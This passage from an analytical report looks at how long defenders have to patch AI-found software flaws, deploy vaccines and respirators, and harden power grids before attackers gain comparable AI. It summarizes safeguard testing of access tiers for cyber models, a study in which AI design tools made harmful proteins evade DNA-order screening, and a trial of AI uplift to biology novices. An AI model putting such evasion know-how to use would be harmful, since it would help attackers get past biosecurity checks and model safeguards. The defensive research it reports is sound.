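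If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have had an equally capable open-weight model by some date between 7 August and 7 November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances. GLM-5.2 kept pace with an older Claude model up to step 11 of the 32-step attack and then stalled. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, did better, but in a joint British and American test it was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models may have improved since April, so the test doesn't show whether Kimi K3 matched Mythos Preview. Still, August now looks too early for an open-weight model to have done so. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months.

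Defenders who joined later got a shorter head start. The table shows the head start in days for three possible dates when attackers catch up with Mythos Preview.

| Defenders and first access in 2026 | Attackers catch up 7 August 2026 | 7 November 2026 | 2 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 or so partners, 7 April | 122 | 214 | 421 |
| About 150 more organizations, 2 June | 66 | 158 | 365 |
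| Users of Claude Security, 21 August | None | 78 | 285 |
| Wider group of verified defenders, 6 October | None | 32 | 239 |

Based on the averages in the previous section, a patch for a serious flaw takes about two weeks to write, and a typical organization takes about 43 days to install it everywhere. That totals less than two months, so even a four-month head start is enough to fix one urgent flaw. It is far too short to fix the thousands that AI has found, since open-source maintainers had probably patched fewer than half of the earliest flaws reported to them after five months.

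A few extra months could still make a large difference. If defenders fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 34 percent after four months and 52 percent after seven. Only the longer head start gets them past the one-half threshold from the extended zero-day model, so the extra three months could change who benefits from more searching.

AI may also shorten defenders' head start by speeding up research. If it made the developers of open models ten times faster at catching up, a six-month head start would shrink to about 18 days. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because developers also need chips and time for training, but defenders would still have to install patches faster to keep the present balance.

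### Who gets access and who benefits

The first objection to restricted access was that it left out most of the people who need protection. According to Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*, the first group was mostly American. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. It started with widely used software, because fixing a flaw there can protect customers who never use the model. This order makes sense when only a few can have access, although customers still have to install the updates.

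The October program reaches much further. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access. The lowest covers investigating break-ins and checking flaws. It is open to security teams at businesses, universities and nonprofits, as well as smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic expects to answer applications for this level within days. The middle level adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test, and the highest is for organizations that test systems such as power grids.

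This answers much of the complaint about eligibility, but a small clinic with no security staff has nobody to submit an application or act on the results. Such clinics will probably benefit only if their suppliers do the work for them. Anthropic also offers free scans to open-source projects, which help more with finding flaws than with fixing them.

A second objection is that early access gives the chosen companies a commercial advantage. Several launch partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and a competitor without the model may find fewer flaws for its customers. ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* suggests that insurers could also come to treat access as a sign of good security. A company outside the program might then pay more for insurance.

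Anthropic has promised to publish lessons from the project and has suggested that an independent body could eventually run this kind of work. It has also widened access and cut the price per unit of text by 60 percent between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. These steps reduce the advantage of early access but don't eliminate it, because a security company that had the model in April could improve its products for months before a competitor started. That may be acceptable in exchange for faster protection, but it is a good reason for someone other than the seller to choose who gets access.

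### Safeguards and states

Once a model is public, defenders' head start depends on its safeguards. If an attacker could bypass Fable 5's safeguards at release, the head start that began on 7 April lasted only about nine weeks against that attacker. Bernardi and colleagues add that somebody may steal or leak a model, and its developer then loses control of it. Meta's Llama leaked a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

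Anthropic blocks most cyber work in its public models and keeps records of how verified users use the less restricted ones. The company tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage attack exercises, with five attempts at each. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the lowest level of verified access, the safeguards stopped 46 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded. With the middle level, they blocked nothing and 34 attempts succeeded.

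Those results show that the levels differ as intended, but they don't show how well the safeguards resist someone determined to get around them. Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the public models sometimes block harmless programming work, and a defender who has not applied for access may face the same block as a criminal.

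Governments with strong hacking agencies may not have had to wait for capable AI, because they can train or steal models and already employ skilled people. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that state-sponsored hackers had spent years gaining footholds in important systems. Patching the flaw that let an intruder in does not remove the intruder. The company now offers operators of critical infrastructure its models, threat research and on-site engineers, which should help them find intruders as well as flaws.

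Restricting access to a model can be worthwhile even if some states already have an equally capable one. Far more criminals than states want to attack a hospital, and most of those criminals can't build their own model. But the evidence on open-weight models is little help in estimating how long defenders' head start lasts against a capable government.

### Protection that takes years

A head start helps defenders much less when a protection takes longer to put in place. If a software company needs three months to repair a product and update its users, a four-month head start lets it finish before attackers catch up. If a different protection takes ten years to install at a steady rate, a seven-month head start covers only about 6 percent of the installation. Doubling the head start raises that to 12 percent, and people are still exposed for almost nine years after attackers catch up.

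Better AI may also help less with protections that take a long time to install. AI can find a weakness in a factory's control system overnight, but the owner may have to wait for new equipment and a day when the factory can shut down. When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it similarly wrote that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. Six months later, it wrote that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

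Work on protections that take a long time to build therefore has to begin when people can forecast a threat, well before a company has a model to share. In 2025, Toner thought people could already forecast AI that helps beginners make known pathogens. She suggested starting then to stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring, and develop vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens.

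## How fast can protection against pathogens reach people?

COVID-19 is the best case for measuring how long protection takes to reach people, because researchers, companies and governments recorded the date of nearly every step.

### Where the time went with COVID-19

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of a vaccine. US regulators authorized it on 18 December.

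| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Finished in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and testing them in the laboratory | 16 March | 63 |
| Early human trials and preparation for the large trial | 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first results | 16 November | 112 |
| Final data and US authorization | 18 December | 32 |

Britain authorized Pfizer and BioNTech's similar vaccine slightly sooner, on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. The previous record was nearly five years, according to *The Global Pandemic Preparedness Summit* by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds research on vaccines against epidemic diseases.

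An AI that designed Moderna's vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. But the design took only two days because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and learning to make vaccines from mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions to cells. For a less familiar pathogen, AI might save much of that earlier work, which the table leaves out.

Manufacturing added little delay to the first doses, because companies started production before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and governments shared the financial risk. The first person outside a trial got a dose on 8 December 2020. Making and delivering billions more took much longer. About half of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose by the middle of 2021, roughly seven months after the first authorization. Low-income countries had reached only about a third of their people by 2024.

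*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that after one year, the share of people with a full course of vaccine was 69 percent in high-income countries, 50 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 30 percent in lower-middle-income countries and under 4 percent in low-income countries. Rich countries had plenty of vaccine from mid-2021, so most of the people still without it were probably adults who had refused or put it off, and children who were not yet eligible. Poor countries mainly lacked doses, though refusal mattered in many of them too. Richer buyers had taken a larger share of the supply, some manufacturers broke their contracts, and some deliveries arrived close to their expiry dates.

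### What the delays cost

Watson and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use. They adjusted a model of the virus's spread until it matched the deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. Because many countries record deaths poorly, the main estimate uses excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in a normal year. Using officially reported COVID-19 deaths instead gives an estimate of 14.4 million. Neither figure includes China.

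The method assumes that the virus would have spread just as easily among unprotected people if nobody had been vaccinated. But governments would probably have kept more restrictions in that case, and people would have been more careful, so the true number of lives saved may be lower. The excess death figures are also partly estimates.

The same model implies that about 6.4 million people died before vaccination began and about 11.6 million in the year after, while vaccines were being distributed. Faster deployment could not have prevented all of the later deaths.

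Watson and colleagues also estimated how many more lives vaccines would have saved if two coverage targets for the end of 2021 had been met. COVAX, an international program for sharing vaccines, had aimed to cover 20 percent of people in poorer countries. Meeting that target would have saved about 157,000 more lives. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted 40 percent coverage in every country, which would have saved about 599,000. Meeting the WHO target would have raised the number of lives saved worldwide by only 3 percent, but it would have more than doubled the number saved in low-income countries.

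The full harm from unequal supply was probably greater. To model the missed targets, Watson and colleagues multiplied the doses each country gave by a constant, so countries that began vaccinating late still begin late in the model. The 40 percent target was also far below the coverage rich countries reached.

Vaccination was very useful even where coverage fell short of the herd immunity threshold, because about 79 percent of the deaths it prevented were among people it protected directly.

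### Getting to a vaccine in 100 days

In response to COVID-19, CEPI proposed having a vaccine ready 100 days after scientists sequence a new pathogen, and the G7 and G20 groups of large economies endorsed the goal. The plan, called the 100 Days Mission, also covers tests and treatments. A COVID-19 vaccine developed on that schedule would have been ready in April 2020. By December there had been almost 70 million cases, according to CEPI's *What will it take?*.

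AI can help most with design. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes language models that help researchers choose which part of a pathogen a vaccine should teach the immune system to recognize. AI can also draft trial plans and predict where an outbreak will provide enough cases for a trial, which could shorten a wait like the 133 days before Moderna's large trial.

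Other time savings have to come from preparation before an outbreak. CEPI wants a library of prototype vaccines for many virus families. If researchers have already tested a vaccine against one virus, they can adapt it to a relative and reuse much of what they know about dose, safety and production. Factories that already make that type of vaccine can then switch products without building a new line. Trial sites can also stay "warm" by keeping trained staff and equipment ready between outbreaks. In October 2026, CEPI committed up to $8.2 million more to a West African network of such sites, according to allAfrica's *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026).

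The immune system takes time to respond to a vaccine, and neither AI nor preparation can remove that delay. Moderna gave its two doses 28 days apart and began counting infections for its main result 14 days after the second. That adds up to 42 days for each volunteer, nearly half of the 100 days. Some vaccines need only one dose, but the body still takes a week or more to respond.

A large trial also has to wait for people to get infected. Suppose 15,000 volunteers receive a placebo and 0.2 percent of them catch the disease each month. That group would produce 30 cases a month, so it would take three months to reach 90. Recruiting twice as many volunteers would halve the wait, but better software would not make the infections happen sooner.

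Moderna's large trial took 112 days to produce results, longer than the 100 days allowed for the entire process. The plan therefore depends on regulators accepting less evidence at first. Devex, a news site on international development, explains that while the large trial continues, regulators might allow a vaccine for people at high risk because it produces a promising immune response and resembles earlier vaccines. This requires knowing which immune measurements predict protection. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that scientists agree on few such measurements and added none in the past year for the diseases it tracks.

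Most people would also still be unprotected when the 100 days end. If a vaccine were authorized on day 100 and reached people as quickly as the COVID-19 vaccines did, about half the people in rich countries would have had a first dose by around day 310. Most people in poor countries would wait years.

### Progress by 2026

In January 2026, the Secretariat judged that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas." Research spending on its priority diseases, excluding COVID-19 and two diseases it had just added to the list, had fallen 29 percent in 2024. In 2025, an American agency ended 22 mRNA projects listed at $500 million. Hantaan virus, which can cause severe kidney disease, had no approved test, drug or vaccine, and no candidate in human trials.

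Some preparations were further along. Regulators had approved 18 vaccines against H5N1 bird flu, and spending on adaptable vaccine technologies rose 30 percent in 2024, before the American cuts. In September 2026, CEPI (2026) announced pledges of $240 million from Ethiopia, Norway and Britain for its next five-year plan. But the Secretariat found that the US government was the largest funder of research on ten of its 13 priority diseases, so a decision by that one government can still undo years of preparation.

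An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the government declared on 15 May 2026, soon tested how fast the system could move. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine. On 27 August, four days after day 100, CEPI announced funding for a fifth vaccine candidate that was still in laboratory and animal research (*African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026).

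A trial of Ervebo, an existing vaccine for a related virus, began in late October. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus joined the trial on 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That was 199 days after the declaration, while Moderna started its large trial 198 days after the coronavirus genome appeared. By this measure, the world was no faster in 2026 than in 2020, despite much better AI.

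Many people fell ill and died during the wait. The country had confirmed more than 7,200 cases and 3,500 deaths by 13 September, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). By the end of November there were over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths.

Gavi, an international organization that buys vaccines for poorer countries, has bought 1.5 million doses of the new vaccine to use if it works, according to allAfrica's *Trial of Experimental Vaccine Against Deadly Bundibugyo Strain Begins*. Buying them in advance removes one later delay. WHO expects the first trial results in January 2027. If they arrive on time, this vaccine will have taken less time to reach its first results than Moderna's did.

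This is a harsher test than a pandemic in rich countries would be. Violence has made it hard for health workers to reach patients, and new cases keep appearing among people nobody was monitoring, according to AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026). Companies also have little commercial reason to develop a vaccine for a rare disease in a poor region. But scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus for 19 years, since 2007. If a prototype vaccine had been tested in that time, it could have entered the trial much earlier, so much of the delay came from not doing this work before the outbreak.

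### Protection that doesn't depend on the pathogen

Respirators are the simplest defense that societies can prepare before anybody knows what the next pathogen is. An N95 respirator catches at least 95 percent of the particles that are hardest to filter, provided it seals against the face. Reusable models with replaceable filters can last for years in storage. Respirators perform well in the laboratory, but results in daily use are less impressive. In a trial among American health workers, Radonovich and colleagues (2019) found that 8.2 percent of the N95 group caught influenza, compared with 7.2 percent of the group given ordinary medical masks. The workers wore their respirators or masks only near patients, so they could still catch influenza elsewhere. The trial is therefore better evidence about part-time use than about wearing a respirator throughout a dangerous outbreak.

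Respirator stockpiles have been far too small for a severe pandemic. At the start of COVID-19, the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95s, while officials thought the country might need 3.5 billion in a year. Building a stockpile need not take long. Buying a $30 reusable respirator for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, and factories making four million a month would finish in about a year. Workers would still need training and respirators that fit.

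Cleaner indoor air protects people without asking them to wear anything. Ventilation replaces the air in a room, and filters remove particles from it. A standard model of airborne infection gives:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−dose)

Here a dose of one means a 63 percent chance of infection. For a given source and length of stay, the dose is roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which the room's air is cleaned. If a long meeting with an infected person carries a 30 percent risk at two air changes an hour, the risk falls to about 11 percent at six. Cleaning the air helps less at close range, where people breathe in particles before a filter can catch them.

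The best evidence from ordinary buildings is encouraging but not conclusive. Gettings and colleagues (2021) studied primary schools in the state of Georgia and found that COVID-19 rates were 39 percent lower in those that had improved ventilation. Those schools may also have been more careful in ways the study didn't measure.

Since 2023, US health authorities have advised at least five air changes an hour, which many older schools and offices do not achieve. Ventilation equipment often lasts 15 to 20 years. If owners upgrade only when they replace old equipment, about 5 to 7 percent of buildings will improve each year, and reaching half of them will take seven to ten years. Portable filters could fill part of the gap within weeks, but only if enough were already stockpiled.

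Far-ultraviolet lamps might clean air faster. They use a shorter wavelength than older germicidal lamps, usually about 222 nanometers, which damages microbes but hardly penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eyes, so people can stay in the room. In a room-sized chamber, Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that such lamps cut the amount of living airborne bacteria by about 98 percent, even as researchers kept adding more. There is much less evidence on how many infections the lamps prevent in real buildings. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms still need ventilation.

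Few buildings have these lamps today. Because the lamps need no new ducts, an electrician could install them faster than a new ventilation system could be installed. But manufacturers would first have to make far more of them and regulators would have to settle safety standards, so widespread use would probably take years.

Sequencing wastewater can start the response earlier, though it doesn't protect anyone directly. Laboratories read fragments of genetic material from sewage and look for sequences that are new or spreading quickly. Most existing programs test only for particular known germs, which works well. In 2022, for example, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and officials offered children extra vaccine doses before anyone was known to be paralyzed.

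Finding an unknown virus is harder because it is rare at first. If one genetic fragment in ten million in the sewage comes from the virus, a laboratory has to read a billion fragments to find about 100. It then has to recognize those as unusual among all the others. Few places do this routinely, and it has not yet caught a new pandemic early.

Earlier detection could still help greatly. If infections double every week, finding an outbreak three weeks sooner means responding when one eighth as many people are infected. A country could cover its main cities and airports with perhaps a few hundred sampling sites, so this network might take only a few years to build, while improving the air in millions of buildings might take a decade or more.

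### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In *Science* in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI design tools could alter known harmful proteins so that the software often failed to recognize them. They made none of the proteins, so they did not show that the altered versions would be harmful.

The researchers warned the developers of the screening software before publishing, as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. The repair took about ten months. Afterward the software caught about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work, and nobody is known to have exploited the weakness before the repair.

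In this case, defenders found the problem first and acted before an attack. The repair was quick because a few programs check orders for many companies. But not every screening provider adopted it, and some DNA suppliers don't screen at all, so an attacker could still order from a supplier with unrepaired screening or none.

### How much AI helps a beginner

An attacker also has to do physical work, and AI may shorten it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment on this question. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups tried laboratory tasks that stood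 in for steps in making a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be chance. Of the people with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and people with AI also got further through most procedures. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

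The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but so few did in either group that the experiment had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial does make a very large benefit from those models unlikely, at least for beginners working alone.

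Practical skill seems to explain part of the result. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches more than reading instructions. AI also gave many wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. A trained biologist might catch the errors and gain more from the same model, so the trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps skilled attackers.

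The work was easier than a real attempt because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, but harder because they had only four hours a day for eight weeks and no human help. Nobody had to combine the tasks into one complete project, so even the nine people who finished had not shown that they could make a dangerous virus.

The result's most obvious limit is that most participants' work used models from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners make biological weapons. Those tests did not show that such help would be enough to make a weapon, but newer models may give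 better instructions and catch more of a beginner's mistakes.

The trial suggests that the attacker's preparation time, P in the formula for the exposure window, was still substantial for beginners in 2025. The trial can't show how long that will last, so it isn't a reason to delay the early work on protective equipment and disease monitoring that Toner recommends.

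## Can physical infrastructure be hardened in time?

A government with a stockpile of respirators can hand them out within weeks. Power grids and waterworks take much longer to protect because they consist of large machines that owners keep for decades. Hardening them means changing or replacing equipment so that an attack or a natural disaster does less damage. Owners have to find the money, order the parts, and keep supplying customers while equipment is off for the work.

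### Why a large transformer takes years to replace

Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again for use. The largest weigh about 400 tons. Pereira (2026) estimates in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* that manufacturers make only about 1.3 large units of each design, so a utility that loses one often can't borrow a neighbor's.

American utilities waited only months for a transformer in 2020. By 2024 the wait was two to four years, according to NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by a council that advises the US president. In the second quarter of 2025, the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid, Power Magazine reported. By May 2026, high-capacity units could take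 up to four years to arrive, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

The wait for grid equipment may get longer. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) models how much equipment the United States could install with the available copper, steel and other materials. If electricity demand grows quickly, it projects a shortage of about 28.5 percent in 2030 across transformers, converters and related equipment. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the shortfall for transformers alone could be nearly 15 percent. These estimates are rough because manufacturers keep much of their production data private, so the model uses material supplies instead.

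Data centers could cause up to two thirds of the shortage, and their developers can pay extra for quick delivery. Building data centers for AI could therefore delay work that protects the grid.

Even without shortages, utilities replace transformers slowly. Engineers usually expect a large one to last about 40 years, and many are already older than their makers intended, according to Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid*. If utilities replace one in 40 each year, a better design will take 20 years to make up half of the large transformers on the grid. Building owners replace ventilation equipment at more than twice that rate.

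When a regulated utility replaces transformers early, it usually has to recover the cost from its customers. A state regulator first decides whether the expense is reasonable, which often takes most of a year, and it is hard to justify paying for protection against an attack that has never happened. Utilities also do much of this work in spring and autumn, when people use less electricity, because taking a transformer out of service during a heat wave could overload the ones still running.

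### A storm rule that took more than a decade

Solar storms disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive electric currents through the ground. These currents can enter the power grid where transformers connect to the ground, and can overheat the transformers or make the voltage collapse. In 1989 a storm blacked out most of Quebec for about nine hours.

The main American effort to prepare began with *Reliability Standards for Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2013), an order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). It required the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards for the grid, to produce two sets of rules. The first would require procedures for running the grid during a storm, and the second would require owners to assess their equipment and protect it where necessary, for example with devices that block storm-induced currents. FERC had proposed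 deadlines of 90 days for the first set and six months for the second, but the final order extended them to six months and 18 months.

In *Reliability Standard for Geomagnetic Disturbance Operations* (2014), FERC approved the operating procedures 13 months after its order. The equipment rules took far longer, as shown by the *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2020) and the compliance dates in *TPL-007-4*, a guide to the standard by Archer, a consultancy.

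| Date | Step toward protecting equipment |
|---|---|
| May 2013 | FERC orders the rules |
| January 2015 | NERC submits a first version |
| September 2016 | FERC approves it and orders changes |
| November 2018 | FERC approves a revised version and orders more changes |
| March 2020 | FERC approves the version with those changes |
| January 2023 | Deadline for owners to assess their systems |
| January 2024 | Deadline for owners to plan any repairs |
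| January 2028 | Deadline for new hardware, if the owner finished its plan in January 2024 |

Owners therefore had more than ten years from the original order before they needed a plan, and some could have more than 14 years before they needed the hardware.

Part of the delay came from uncertainty about the storms. The first version of the standard used a model storm that averaged effects over wide areas, which could hide stronger local effects, so FERC had NERC change it. Ontario postponed several of its deadlines so experts could develop a model storm for the province, according to IESO's *Ontario Enforcement Dates for TPL-007-4 GMD Planning Standard*. AI could speed up this kind of modeling. It would probably save less time on public comments and on the vote, in which industry and other interested parties must approve each standard.

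NERC's *Informational Filing of North American Electric Reliability Corporation* reports that no owner had asked for extra time by December 2024. This is only weak evidence that the deadlines are realistic, because owners who finished their plans in January 2024 still had three years to install hardware.

Regulators can work faster after an attack. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California. FERC ordered a standard for physical security in March 2014 and approved it that November. It was much easier to agree on the danger after a substation had been damaged than when experts had to model a storm.

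### Controllers that owners can't easily patch

Small industrial computers called controllers open valves at water plants and circuit breakers in substations. Unlike an office computer, a controller may run for 20 years, and restarting it to install a patch can mean stopping the plant. The owner also has to make sure the patch doesn't disturb the process, and the manufacturer may have stopped writing patches. Many controllers don't check who sent a command before obeying it. An ordinary patch often can't fix this, because the flaw is part of how the controllers communicate.

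Owners can instead make controllers harder to reach. Segmentation divides a network into parts with only a few guarded connections between them, so an intruder who steals an office worker's password can't immediately operate the pumps. Some plants use one-way devices that let measurements out but no commands in. The separation is rarely complete, because engineers bring in laptops and suppliers connect remotely to do repairs. Lohn suggests that an AI agent that gets inside might also work without further contact with the attacker.

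A single plant can close an unnecessary connection in a day, but changing a whole industry takes years. NERC's *CIP-003-11 Implementation Plan* (2024) gives grid companies 36 months to adopt new security controls, because they have to hire and train staff, rearrange networks and buy equipment.

Manual operation limits the damage when an intruder gets through. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Crews restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. This worked because the breakers still had manual controls and the utilities had people who could use them. If 30 substations each need an hour's work, six crews can finish in five hours, not counting travel, but two crews need 15. An attack on many utilities at once would also leave fewer crews to lend to neighboring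 utilities.

Official reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe attackers exploiting simple weaknesses. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and released water for four hours, and Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. That December, American agencies and their foreign partners warned that similar groups were reaching control systems through remote connections exposed to the internet, often with weak or default passwords. Usually, operators temporarily couldn't monitor their equipment and had to intervene manually.

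A more serious attack hit Poland on 29 December 2025. The national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, reported in January 2026 that the attackers had struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They damaged controllers at the farms and cut the farms' communication with the grid operator, but electricity production and heating continued. The attackers also struck a manufacturing company the same day, and CERT Polska suspected that they had used a language model to help write the program that erased files there.

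In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected that faster attacks on newly published flaws would increase the threat to critical infrastructure, especially poorly protected control equipment. AI could also make it easier to search the internet for exposed controllers. But in the Norwegian and Polish cases, owners could have removed some of the weaknesses by changing passwords or requiring a second proof of identity. Those fixes take days or weeks, so the slow replacement of controllers is a poor reason to delay them.

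### Building for threats nobody has seen

Equipment that lasts for decades will face threats that its designers knew nothing about. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of the US Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles. The submarines deter an attack because an enemy can't easily find and destroy them.

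Suppose AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the 12 submarines had made its first deployment, the field would have made a century of progress and reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. The Navy expects the class to serve into the 2080s, so submarine detection would already be about 50 years beyond what planners expected the last boat to face at the end of its life. Pruet and colleagues think no country has institutions ready for "a century of military science occurring every decade."

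The example is an illustration, not a forecast, and it concerns scientific knowledge rather than working equipment. A rival would still have to build the sensors, place them across an ocean and connect them to weapons that could act on a sighting, so its preparation time (P in the exposure-window formula) could be long. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's military effect depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. The need to absorb AI would also slow the side hunting for submarines. Grid owners have less reason to feel reassured, because an attack on their controllers may need only software.

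Faster research also makes it harder to decide when to build. If research moved ten times faster, a five-year project would take as long as 50 years' worth of research at the old pace. An owner might reasonably wait for a better design, but if a better one appears every year, an owner who keeps waiting will never build.

One way to harden infrastructure faster is to make equipment easy to change. Suppose leaving space and connections for a future protective device adds $1 million to the cost of a substation. If the owner later needs the device, installing it costs $4 million in the prepared substation and $10 million in an unprepared one. Preparation saves money on average if the chance of needing the device is more than one in six. It may be worthwhile at even lower odds, because it also shortens the installation. But it only helps against threats that a device of roughly that kind can stop.

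### From decision to protection at one utility

A utility's assessment might find that a severe solar storm could damage ten of its large transformers, and the utility might decide to replace them with tougher ones. The storm rule would give it a year to draw up a plan. This example assumes that its regulator approves the spending within that year, and that the utility can install two transformers every spring and two every autumn without risking a blackout. If it ordered the transformers at the end of the year, they would take about 30 months to arrive, based on the average wait of 128 weeks in the 2025 survey.

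| Stage | Months at the 2025 pace | Months if planning and manufacturing are ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and approval | 12 | 1 |
| Wait for delivery | 30 | 3 |
| From the first installation to the last | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 66 | 28 |

At the 2025 pace, the first two transformers would enter service after three and a half years and the last two after five and a half. The storm rule allows four years after the plan for new hardware, so the utility would have eight of the ten in place by the deadline. It could apply for an extension, since NERC accepts equipment delays beyond the owner's control. With the 50-week waits that Wood Mackenzie found in 2021, the utility would have finished in about four years.

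In the last column, making two stages ten times faster cuts the project's length by only a little more than half, because the utility still has to keep the power on while it works. In the earlier air-cleaning example, deployment had to become at least five times faster to keep up with research that was ten times faster. To match that, this utility would need to finish in about 13 months, which would require installing several times as many transformers each season.

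### Could AI and robots build faster?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI that can do researchers' work would likely lead to an explosion of research, and then to an "industrial explosion," in which factories and robots build more factories and robots. The industrial explosion would also require machines that can replace most human labor in the physical economy, including the labor of making more machines. If that happens, a shortage of workers would no longer limit how quickly utilities get new equipment.

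The existing economy would still have to build the first robot factories. Specialized equipment for a transformer factory can take two to four years to get, according to Transformers Magazine's *Transformer shortage fuels grid investment*, and engineers need training to work on custom designs. National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* reports that only one American company makes the special steel needed for conventional transformer cores. T&D World's *Powering the Grid* describes a Canadian factory for transformer insulation that will not be finished until 2028. Manufacturers also hesitate to expand because demand has collapsed after past booms, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*.

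Research could speed up before construction does, since much of it can run on existing computers. If research becomes ten times faster now and construction catches up five years later, those five years would produce 50 years' worth of research at the old pace. An industrial explosion would then protect people against later threats but do little about those that appear in the first five years. The gap would be shorter if capable robots were already common when research accelerated, or if much of the research had to wait for new laboratories.

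AI can help sooner with work that doesn't need robots, such as preparing permit applications, planning maintenance and looking for designs that suit many sites. Kaufmann Electric, which builds substations, now uses one transformer design for about 80 percent of its projects, according to pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026). This avoids much of the planning that a custom design requires. Software can also let a transformer carry more power when conditions allow, but Yao and Dvorkin find that this relieves only part of the shortage.

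Robots might also save time at the substation. If a crew needs four weeks to replace a transformer and robots could do it in one, a utility could replace more transformers each season without having more out of service at once. That would shorten the only stage of the utility's timeline that had stayed the same. But the robots would have to safely work around high-voltage equipment and handle loads of up to 400 tons, which is much harder than working in a factory designed for them.

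### Recovering faster instead

Owners can also reduce the harm from an attack by restoring service sooner. Suppose a transformer has a 2 percent chance of being destroyed each year and a replacement takes 128 weeks. On average, it will be out of service for about 2.6 weeks a year. Hardening that halves the risk cuts this to 1.3 weeks. Even without hardening, a spare that crews can install in four weeks cuts it to less than a tenth of a week.

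A spare transformer can also replace the original no matter what destroyed it, so the owner doesn't have to predict the threat. In a 2012 American trial, crews moved three specially designed transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in less than six days. Most existing transformers would take longer, because the trial units were built to be easier to transport and the crews had prepared for the move.

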